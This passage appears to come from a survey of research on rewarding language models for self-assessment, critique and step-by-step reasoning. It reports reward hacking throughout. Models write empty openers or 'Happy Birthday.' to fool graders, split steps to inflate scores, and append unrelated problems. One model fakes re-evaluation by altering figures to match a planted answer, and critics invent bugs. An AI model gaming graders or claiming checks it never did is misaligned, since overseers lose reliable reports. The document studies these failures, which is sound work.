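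The reward models seem to represent the bias against hedging and the bias towards agreement differently. Removing one direction from the activations greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but a similar correction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. The two biases may therefore need separate remedies, even though both could come from favouring whatever is pleasant to read at that moment, first a definite answer and then agreement.

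Telling raters to reward doubt might make models' first answers more honest but encourage retractions, and telling them to reward firmness could do the reverse. Rewarding doubt also lets models cheat by hedging if graders penalise false claims more than vague ones. As a precaution, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discounts a caption's reward by about 10 percent for each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. This doesn't show that models would have hedged systematically without the discount.

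None of these studies asked people to rate how well a model doubted itself or changed its mind, so they do not show how raters would score such reflection. In the data Zhou's team analysed, raters judged whole texts. The evidence that agreement earns reward comes mainly from learned graders, and the studies of challenges measured finished models without training them. Still, the studies make it likely that raters' general preferences would influence their scores for reflection.

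### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can avoid relying on raters' preferences by training a model to predict whether its answer will be right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open-weight models, on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its prediction before answering, and answered without writing out its reasoning.

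The researchers added a probe to each model that reads a number between 0 and 1 from the activations, and trained the probe and model together so that this number would match the model's measured accuracy. On test topics not seen in training, the predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on average. The correlation before training was 0.04, but that figure comes from asking the models for an estimate in words, so some of the improvement may come from reading activations instead of text.

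The average hides an important failure. To see it, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two properties of a model's answers:

accuracy on a question = probability the model gives to the right option

output consistency = 1 − (entropy of its answer probabilities / logarithm of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Output consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability, and 1 if it always picks the same one. The formula does not depend on which answer is right.

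Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 97 percent and each of the other three options 1 percent. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if C is right, but its output consistency is about 0.88 in both cases. On another question, it gives the right option 40 percent and each of the others 20 percent, so its accuracy is 0.40 and its consistency only 0.04. A prediction that rises with consistency will be higher for the first question than for the second, even if C is right and the model almost always gets the first question wrong.

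That is roughly what happened on unfamiliar topics. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B trained on some medical subjects and predicted its accuracy on others, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with how consistently it answered and at 0.81 with how often it was right. It was badly overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. Its predictions also never fell below 25 percent, the rate for guessing, though its accuracy on many questions was lower.

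The results were much better on arithmetic, where the same model's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.99, against 0.84 for consistency. The test problems were a separate category, but they closely resembled the training problems. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine questions, the predictions again followed consistency. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the prediction tended to follow consistency.

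Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned to read how concentrated their own beliefs were, which works for any question, and also learned which kinds of question they tend to get right, as an outside observer might. Only the second ability can catch a firmly held error, and it does not carry over to new subjects. They point out that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so its activations may contain no sign of the error. They also cite evidence that people's confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

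Confidence predictions that follow consistency are still useful, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. They are partial monitoring rather than shallow reflection. But a user who sees high confidence on an unfamiliar topic learns mainly that the model would give the same answer again. This may partly be specific to small models answering from memory, since the study excluded very large models and reasoning texts. The trained models also produced only a number, and the added training left them unable to answer questions, so the experiment does not show how a model would write about its doubts.

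### Rewarding accurate self-judgement

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence in the text itself. They mainly aimed for faithful calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it would give the same answer if asked repeatedly.

During training, the model writes several replies to each question and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. Each reply earns rewards for faithful scores, correct answers, confidence that matches accuracy, and following the required format. The training algorithm reinforces replies that earn more than the average for the same question.

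The new step has the model judge its own confidence scores. Suppose a reply has ten sentences, and eight of the scores are close to the consistency that the researchers measured. The true faithfulness level is 0.8. The model, without seeing this figure, estimates the level, and its estimate earns a value Z:

Z = 1 − (estimated level − true level)²

An estimate of 0.7 gives Z = 0.99, and an estimate of 0.1 gives Z = 0.51. If a reply is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, which is 1.99 or 1.51 here. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no such increase, so accurate self-judgement cannot make up for poor confidence scores. In this method, metacognitive feedback is a reward for accurate self-judgement, and no person rates how thoughtful the reply sounds.

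Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and tested on ten datasets. The averages for the two larger models were:

| Model and training | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
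| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen, with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The feedback helped Qwen the most, since its faithfulness did not improve under ordinary reinforcement learning. The models also became better at judging their own faithfulness as training went on.

Results on the Brier score, which here measures the gap between a model's underlying confidence and whether it was right, are less consistent. Llama's score was worse with metacognitive feedback (0.26) than without it (0.20). The extra step strengthens only the reward for faithfulness, which may have reduced the relative influence of the rewards that depend on truth. Qwen's score, however, improved with the feedback.

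A separate model then turned the confidence scores into phrases such as "I think" or "probably", and faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges preferred this wording to that of an earlier method in 95 to 98 percent of comparisons, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Both systems hedge, so the result does not contradict the bias towards plain statements, but it suggests that people object less to doubt when it is well phrased. The judgements were not used in training, so the model could not learn to improve them by changing its confidence scores. Developers who want people to rate the style of a reflection could keep style separate from confidence in the same way.

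Rewarding faithfulness does not correct confident errors. A model that picks B in 97 of 100 attempts when the answer is C is perfectly faithful if it says it is 97 percent sure. It can also earn the full reward for judging that statement to be faithful. Only the rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy penalize the error, and both require questions with known answers.

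The training also covers monitoring more than control. None of its rewards requires the model to look something up, try again or decline to answer when its confidence is low, although Liu and colleagues hope that better self-assessment will support such behaviour. The rewards do not cover how the model responds when a user objects, so a model could report its confidence faithfully in a first reply and still abandon a correct answer when asked whether it is sure.

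## Critiques rated by people

A critique has to state what is wrong and where, unlike a hedge such as "I may be wrong". Researchers have trained models to criticise answers and asked people to judge the criticism, and one team then trained a model on those judgements. This is the closest laboratory case to training on ratings of reflection, though the model usually criticises an answer it did not write.

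### Detecting a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and its critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. Raters judged whether each summary had flaws and whether each critique identified a real one. The models learned by imitating people's critiques and judgements, without reinforcement learning. The researchers note that models trained this way are unlikely to write critiques that no person would have written.

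Raters who could see eight of the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than raters working alone. To check whether these raters were accepting bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Raters with the model's help found that flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for raters without help. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted critiques valid and 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so the help let raters find more real flaws with little loss of accuracy.

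Raters could mark a critique as helpful even if it addressed only a minor error. In one sample, a model summarised the former US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's views on human rights. All five of its critiques of that summary were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and none addressed whether the summary represented his views correctly. The rater marked three as helpful.

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model: writing answers, telling good answers from bad ones, and explaining what is wrong with an answer. They measured the first by the average quality of a single answer. For the other two, the model wrote two answers, the researchers selected one, and the quality of the selected answers measured the ability. To measure detection, they selected the answer that the model considered less likely to have a flaw. To measure criticism, they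 had the model criticise both answers, had a person judge how valid and severe the critiques were, and selected the answer with the less serious criticism.

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of questions right. Making two independent attempts at each question and always picking a correct answer when there is one would raise this to 84 percent. Suppose also that selecting by the model's own yes-or-no judgement gives 78 percent, while selecting by its critiques gives 70. The model can then detect some flaws that it does not state in a form a person accepts.

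The researchers found such a gap on summaries, where it was about as large in big models as in small ones, and on a logic puzzle. But on addition and reading comprehension, the critiques selected better answers than the yes-or-no judgements did. That may be because an outside checker discards invalid critiques, while nothing corrects the model's own judgement.

A rater who sees only a complaint about spelling may therefore miss something that the model could detect. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the style of a person who often writes flawed summaries. It could then tell that a summary is probably poor without identifying what is wrong with it, so it isn't necessarily leaving out a flaw it has detected.

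### Bugs that people planted

Two years later, another OpenAI team used ratings of criticism to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Such criticism is hard to rate. A critic can claim that a program has an obscure security problem, and a rater who doesn't know the software library may be unable to tell whether the claim is true. The rater may also overlook a serious bug that the critic failed to mention.

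The team therefore paid contractors to plant bugs. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on these questions:

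- whether it included the planted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problems
- whether it contained a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint
- whether it contained a "fake problem"
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall

The team then used the overall rankings to train the critic with RLHF, so people's ratings of the criticism itself shaped the model.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The team also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and earlier raters had caught. On these, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63 percent of comparisons with a contractor's and in 63 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT's.

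People working alone invented the fewest bugs and made the fewest trivial complaints, followed by contractors working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call CriticGPT's rate of both faults "still quite high".

The improvement over ChatGPT shows that training on rated criticism does not have to make the criticism shallower. But the evidence that the critic catches planted bugs is stronger than the evidence that it avoids inventing bugs. Contractors know about the bug they planted, but they still have to work out whether the critic's other claims are true. If training had made some invented problems more convincing, raters would have missed more of them and so counted fewer, as Wen's raters accepted more wrong programs after the model's training.

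Planting bugs seems to have been important. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations by GPT-4, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the ratings were too inconsistent. Raters often disagreed about which critique of ordinary flawed code was better, and they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. In the worked model, a planted bug raises the share of errors that raters catch, because they can see when a fluent critique has missed the bug.

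CriticGPT also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. And a critique that raters like may not help them reach the right verdict. In a separate trial, critiques from an early critic gave no significant help to contractors who had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running the code.

### Why thorough critics invent more

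In one of the published samples, CriticGPT reviewed a program that should open files only if they are in a particular folder. It correctly warned that comparing the start of the file's path with the folder's name was insecure, because a user could create another folder with a similar name. It also objected that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities, although the request had not mentioned writing to files and read-only access is normally safer. The critique ends with the stock demand that the issues "must be addressed", and the other two samples end with similar demands.

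McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but longer critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Suppose each comment independently has a 30 percent chance of identifying the one serious bug and a 20 percent chance of being invented. Two comments would catch the bug 51 percent of the time and include an invented bug 36 percent of the time. With five comments, those figures would rise to 83 and 67 percent.

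If raters reward severe findings they can't check, a critic can easily raise its score by inventing them. An alarming claim about working code is then the equivalent of a shallow "let me double-check". CriticGPT's raters were told to favour accurate, concise critiques, and reinforcement learning alone produced a cautious critic. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less complete.

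To make the critic more thorough without retraining it, the team used a search procedure. It repeatedly forces the model to quote another passage of the code and comment on it, keeps the more promising versions, and ends with 28 candidate critiques. It then selects the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

If the modifier is 0.5, a fifth comment is worth including only if it lowers the reward model's score by less than 0.5. At the team's four settings, critiques averaged two to five quoted passages. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would most help raters. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better balance than the model did at any setting, often by deleting comments.

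Invented bugs can also damage later training. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing these bugs. The mistaken labels could then be used to train the next model.

### Invented flaws in newer critics

Models invent flaws even without training on ratings of criticism. For *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025), one of the researchers read 25 critiques by a model with no special training as a critic. Six were too generic to help, five looked right but failed closer scrutiny, and five contained factual errors.

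Training reduces the problem without removing it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can read a whole project and run the code. People who evaluated its comments found fewer incorrect ones than in reviews by GPT-5, which saw only the proposed change. But catching more bugs still meant raising more false alarms, and the team chose to miss some bugs so that developers would trust the reviewer. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

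chance of being right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A warning about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has at least a 21 percent chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the chance must be at least 75 percent. Under this rule, every invented flaw counts against the critic, while a rater lowers the score only for those they recognize as invented.

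A critic can also invent flaws when its reward depends on the truth. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model called a verifier to find problems in mathematical proofs and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If a proof fails at its fourth step, a verifier that invents an error in the second step and gives the proof 0 gets the full reward if only its score is checked. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses too, trained a separate grader on those ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this grader's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. This is another case of training on people's ratings of criticism, and the experts could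 check the mathematics. However, the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy that grader.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also rewards a verifier for analyses that agree with the experts' findings. Its pipeline then accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. If the checks were independent and each caught 30 percent of flawed proofs, together they would catch 94 percent. But if each wrongly rejected 5 percent of sound proofs, together they would reject 34 percent.

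### Rewarding the revision

Developers can instead reward a critique for improving the answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) does this using preferences between revised answers, so nobody has to rate the critique. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that rewarding successful revision made critiques more useful to the revising model. Developers can also apply this test to critiques written by people. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people have to write criticism that leads a model to the corrected video caption, which exposes omissions and false claims.

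But a critic rewarded only for the revisions it leads to can be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model answered school mathematics problems, a second criticised the answers, and the first revised them. Rewarding the critic for correct revised answers made it too cautious, so it protected right answers but led to few corrections of wrong ones. Rewarding the change in correctness had the same result, which makes sense because the critic cannot affect the first answer.

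Xi and colleagues then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a critic that approves them all earns 16 points. One that challenges them all, and so corrects half the wrong answers but makes 30 percent of the right ones wrong, earns 21.2 points even though only 66 answers end up right.

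Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. The first rewards it for correctly judging whether an answer is right, and the second adds a reward for good revisions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report gains of 9.02 percent on tasks like those in training and 5.70 percent on others. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar pattern in web design, where training in stages worked better than rewarding only correct judgements, rewarding only useful revisions, or combining both rewards from the start.

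Saunders and colleagues compared revisions made with and without a critique to separate the effect of the critique from that of a retry. Critiques appeared to help only if the researchers selected the best of several, and choosing the best of eight revisions made without a critique seemed to work at least as well. A reward for revision should therefore count only improvement beyond what a plain retry would achieve.

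The mathematics experiments also relied on known answers. If people judge the revised answers instead, a model can be rewarded for critiques that make a wrong answer more persuasive. Training on approval made wrong answers more persuasive in Wen's experiment.

### Criticising one's own answer

A critic of someone else's work has a reason to find faults, so it typically fails by inventing them or raising trivial ones. A model reviewing its own answer may lose points for admitting a mistake, which gives it a reason to approve the answer. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The model could, however, improve its proofs when given outside criticism.

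They changed this behaviour by rewarding the self-review as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × self-review's score

The self-review scores well if it predicts the verifier's score and gives valid reasons. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why gets 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate review gets 1. The model therefore gets more for admitting an error than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it first. Learned graders supplied both scores, so the method still depends on their ability to recognise valid criticism.

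A model may also miss errors in its own work because it has the same blind spots when it reviews as when it writes, but the evidence for this is modest. *ACT as Human* (2025) had models look for mistakes in image labels. On a set of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2,805 labels when it reviewed its own work, compared with 2,692 for the best critic among the other models. The difference would be even smaller with a typical critic instead of the best one.

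OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers revised their code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by a model, and after 53 percent of its comments on code written by people. The reviewer may be worse at criticising code like its own, but developers may also treat the two kinds of code differently, and they sometimes act on incorrect comments.

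*ReCrit* (2026) points out that when a model is trained to respond to criticism, a reward for the final answer gives the same score to a model that was right all along and one that corrected a mistake. It also gives the same score to a model that could not solve the problem and one that abandoned a right answer under criticism. *ReCrit* therefore bases the reward on whether the answer was right before the criticism and whether it was right after.

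Raters can check a critique of someone else's code more easily than they can check reflection. CriticGPT quotes the line it objects to, so the rater can look at that line. When a model writes "I went back over the third step and it holds", the rater can check the step but not whether the model went back over it. Planting errors also works less well for testing reflection. If researchers insert a mistake into a model's draft and the model finds it, that doesn't show that the model would notice its own mistakes.

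## Learned graders of reasoning steps

People can check a reasoning text by marking each step right or wrong, just as CriticGPT's raters could check a quoted line of code. Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected such marks for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, became the usual training data for process reward models, the learned graders that score each step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 800,000 human labels on solutions to about 12,000 mathematics problems.

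The labelers judged whether steps were correct, not how well a model doubted or checked itself. But a reflective sentence in a solution is part of a step, so a grader trained on their labels has to score it too.

### From step labels to a reward

A process reward model takes in the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs a number. In a common version, the number is the probability that the step is correct. Developers fit the grader to people's labels by minimising, on average over all steps,

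loss = −log(probability that the grader gave to the person's label)

If the grader gives a step a 90 percent chance of being correct, the loss is 0.11 when the person marked it correct and 2.30 when the person marked it wrong.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely it is to lead to the right final answer. A reflective phrase such as "Let me double-check that" contains no error, so a grader trained on correctness labels should not mark it down. A grader trained to predict whether the final answer will be right should raise the phrase's score only if solutions containing it reach the right answer more often.

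Developers often choose between finished solutions by comparing each one's lowest step score, since one bad step can ruin a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on PRM800K and used an approximation of this rule to choose among 1,024 answers to each MATH problem. The chosen answer was right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the most common answer and 42.4 percent for a single answer.

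Such graders have worked less well for training models than for choosing among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues find that rewards for whole solutions sometimes work better in reinforcement learning, and that models can exploit noisy step scores. In its report on R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. A grader that chooses among finished solutions scores a fixed set of texts, but training changes the texts in whatever way raises the score.

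### Adding up step scores

Reinforcement learning has to decide how much credit each step deserves for what follows it. The standard method adds up the scores from that step to the end:

summed credit for step t = score of t + γ × score of t+1 + γ² × score of t+2 + …

The discount factor γ makes distant steps count for less, and setting it to 1 counts them all equally. Cheng and colleagues propose using the worst step instead:

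minimum credit for step t = lowest score from t to the end, if t is at or before the worst step; otherwise 0

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 in four steps and gets 398. With invented scores and γ at 1, the two rules give these credits:

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the product of 17 and 24." | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| "Let's split 24 into 20 and 4." | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
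| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58." | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| "So the answer is 398." | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Positive credit makes a step more likely and negative credit makes it less likely, ignoring the comparison with other responses that training also makes. Summed credit therefore encourages the two opening steps and discourages the calculation. The whole text scores 1.0, but the model would get 1.6 by stopping after the second step, and even more by adding more remarks about how to approach the problem.

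This happened in the experiments. In one example, a model wrote three steps that set up a problem about rotating a complex number, then six that tried to solve it but contained errors. Summed credit was 2.54 for the first step and fell to −1.24 for the seventh. Models trained this way learned to write about solving problems without solving them. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one listed seven reasonable steps, such as "Simplify the Expression by Combining Constant Terms", but did none of them and never calculated a value.

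For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, training with summed credit collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to about 30 percent. Training with minimum credit and the same grader raised the average to 49.3 percent, slightly above the 48.3 percent from training on correct answers. It also needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, chosen before any later decline.

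Minimum credit removes the reward for piling up easy steps, but it doesn't make a model finish its solution. In the multiplication example, the two opening steps alone have a minimum of 0.7, which is still better than −0.5. Cheng and colleagues found that every run that relied only on the step grader eventually failed in an extreme version of this way, with the model writing only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all and getting high scores. With the Qwen mathematics model, this began at about update 270. The grader reads from left to right, so its score for a polite opening can't take into account that no solution follows.

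The remaining failure arose when the researchers tried subtracting the average step score of other responses from each step's score, which penalised solutions with more steps. Because a blank line marked the end of a step, the model learned to leave out blank lines, so its whole solution counted as one step. The grader then had to score a single long passage, which defeats the purpose of grading steps.

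Cheng and colleagues point out that backtracking and verification can improve reasoning, so a model that learns to produce them to earn a grader's reward may also solve more problems.

### Splitting, merging and appending

Rahman and colleagues used a model instead of people to label the steps in their training data. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89 percent of 788 steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check. They then trained graders on the majority-vote labels, including one that explains its judgement of each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution.

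One of their rewards combined the steps with the verdict:

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the grader accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rejected solution has five steps, one of them wrong. It scores 0.4 × 4/5, or 0.32. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19, the solution scores 0.4 × 19/20, or 0.38, even though the error remains.

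Models learned to split their work into more steps. Early in training, one model solved a problem in 19 steps. Later it took 39 steps on the same problem, spreading simple additions over several lines. Repeating a correct calculation also adds a correct step, so needless double-checks would increase this reward too.

A different formula had the opposite effect. It gave each step a score of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, then compared steps across all solutions. A correct step in a five-step solution earned 0.2, while the only step in a one-step solution could earn 1. Models began putting everything into a single step.

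Models could also exploit the overall verdict. Without rules on format, they attempted the assigned problem, then added an unrelated problem that they could solve. The grader judged the added problem and gave full credit, while accuracy on three of the test benchmarks fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless a response had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

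With that rule in place, a model whose only reward was the verdict of the grader that explains itself averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 34.5 percent before reinforcement learning. Training on known answers reached 43.9 percent. Training with a learned grader can therefore improve real skill, at least where the grader can check the work. Training was less stable when the model was rewarded for matching the most common of its own 16 answers. After about 150 updates, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

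### Openers that pass for answers

Sometimes the weakness is in the grader's judgement rather than the formula. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the grader, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked them correct.

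The grader's task was easier than scoring steps. It was given the question, the right answer and the response, and only had to check whether the response matched the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of graders on questions from five datasets, using ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The paper's summary gives false positive rates as high as 80 percent, but some rates in the detailed results are higher. The large Qwen grader accepted "Thought process:" on 67 to 91 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 54 percent of school arithmetic questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 58 percent of MATH questions.

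Larger graders sometimes accepted more of the empty responses than smaller ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted an average of 66.8 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. Having the graders reason before deciding and taking a majority vote lowered the large model's rate to 50.9 percent but raised the small model's to 40.4 percent. Removing the question from the grader's prompt helped far more on mathematics, cutting the large model's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6 percent to zero. This suggests that graders may sometimes respond to the question instead of comparing the two answers.

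To fix the weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 grading examples and had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled it as a wrong answer. They then trained two graders on both the old and new examples.

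The smaller grader's false positive rate averaged 0.1 percent, with a worst case of 2.9 percent. None of the ten test responses had appeared among the new examples, so the grader had learned more than to reject specific phrases. It still agreed closely with people's verdicts on ordinary answers. But most of the improvement came from ordinary training, since a grader built from the same starting model and trained on the original 160,000 examples already averaged 1.1 percent, although its worst case was 11.5 percent.

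The low rates apply to a fixed list of phrases, but a model in training can keep finding new ones. Zhao and colleagues found more phrases that fool graders by searching for ones with similar meanings. "Mental process", for example, fooled GPT-4o on 16.1 percent of school arithmetic questions. They also suggest that wording associated with reflection, self-verification and backtracking could fool graders, but leave that to future work. Their results show that graders can mistake an announcement of reasoning for an answer, but don't show that "I have checked this" has the same effect.

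### A model that grades itself

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school arithmetic problems without using known answers. After the model solved each problem, the same model read the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as it did in training with known answers.

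When the researchers continued training well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions became formulaic, with repeated answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one example, Danny has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is 3. The model gives the answer 12 before doing any work, adds the order up to $18, and then writes "18 − 18 + 12 = 12".

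This is close to shallow reflection, because the model writes that its reasoning is sound without doing the reasoning. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the grader's mistakes to acquiescence bias, a term from survey research for people's tendency to answer yes. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The trained model found kinds of text that most of the graders accepted.

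Changing the grader's question changed what the model learned. Rentschler and Roberts put the right answer in the prompt during training and a random one during testing. A model trained with the grader question "Is the answer correct?" tended to justify whatever number it was given. In a problem about downloads, the right answer was 366 but the prompt gave 540. The model calculated 366, wrote "Let's re-evaluate", repeated the calculation and got 366 again. It then changed the third month's figure from 126 to 300, which made the total 540.

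Another model was rewarded when a learned grader judged that its solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer did not match the given one. This model ignored the false number often enough to get over 80 percent right. In this case, grading the reasoning reduced empty re-evaluation, but rewarding known answers did not, because the model trained that way also learned to copy the number in the prompt.

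### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the late collapse by showing the grader the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the grader saw answers to 10 percent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1 percent.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose that when the grader has no answer to compare with, a show of certainty raises the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the grader has the correct answer and the model's answer is wrong, the probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.001, lowering the reward by 6.9. With these invented numbers, always giving confident wrong answers lowers the model's average reward once the grader has the correct answer for more than about 1.4 percent of prompts. The model is not told which prompts those are, so it cannot limit its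 show of certainty to the others.

Cheng and colleagues also found that adding known answers for a tenth of the problems stabilised training with minimum credit. With this mixture, the Qwen mathematics model averaged 53.3 percent, their best result, though most of its lead came from one small benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, training on step scores, known answers or both gave averages between 45 and 46 percent. The mixture also did best with two other starting models, but by smaller margins, so its effect on stability is clearer than its effect on accuracy.

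When Cheng and colleagues used summed credit, training collapsed at the same point whether or not they included true answers for a tenth of the problems. If the step scores favour opening remarks strongly enough, an occasional reward for the right answer cannot outweigh them. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, rare audits with heavy penalties were barely better than no audits, so Rentschler and Roberts's 1 percent may not be enough in other settings.

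Checking final answers against known ones also fails to penalize some bad reasoning. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that used known answers for some problems. Late in training, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer. The answer check rewarded these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers stopped rewarding solutions that a program identified as repetitive, the model repeated itself using near-synonyms that the program missed.

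For reflection, this means that comparing a model's results with true answers can discourage it from saying wrong results are correct, but cannot show whether it checked the results it got right. True answers are also unavailable for questions such as whether to lend money to a brother.

### Grading stated knowledge and plans

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, apply learned graders most directly to metacognition. Before answering, the model has to list the knowledge that the problem requires and write a plan. If it gets stuck or notices that it has missed something, it can add a "lookback" that states what was missing and what it has now recalled. A learned grader scores three things, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is their sum:

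- knowledge = (required facts listed at the start + required facts recovered in a lookback) / all required facts
- regulation = consistency with the model's own plan × (1 − 0.3 if it took a shortcut around the plan)
- correctness = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0

Chen and colleagues trained two small Qwen models and used a much larger one as the grader. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the list of required facts for each of about 32,000 training problems in science and medicine.

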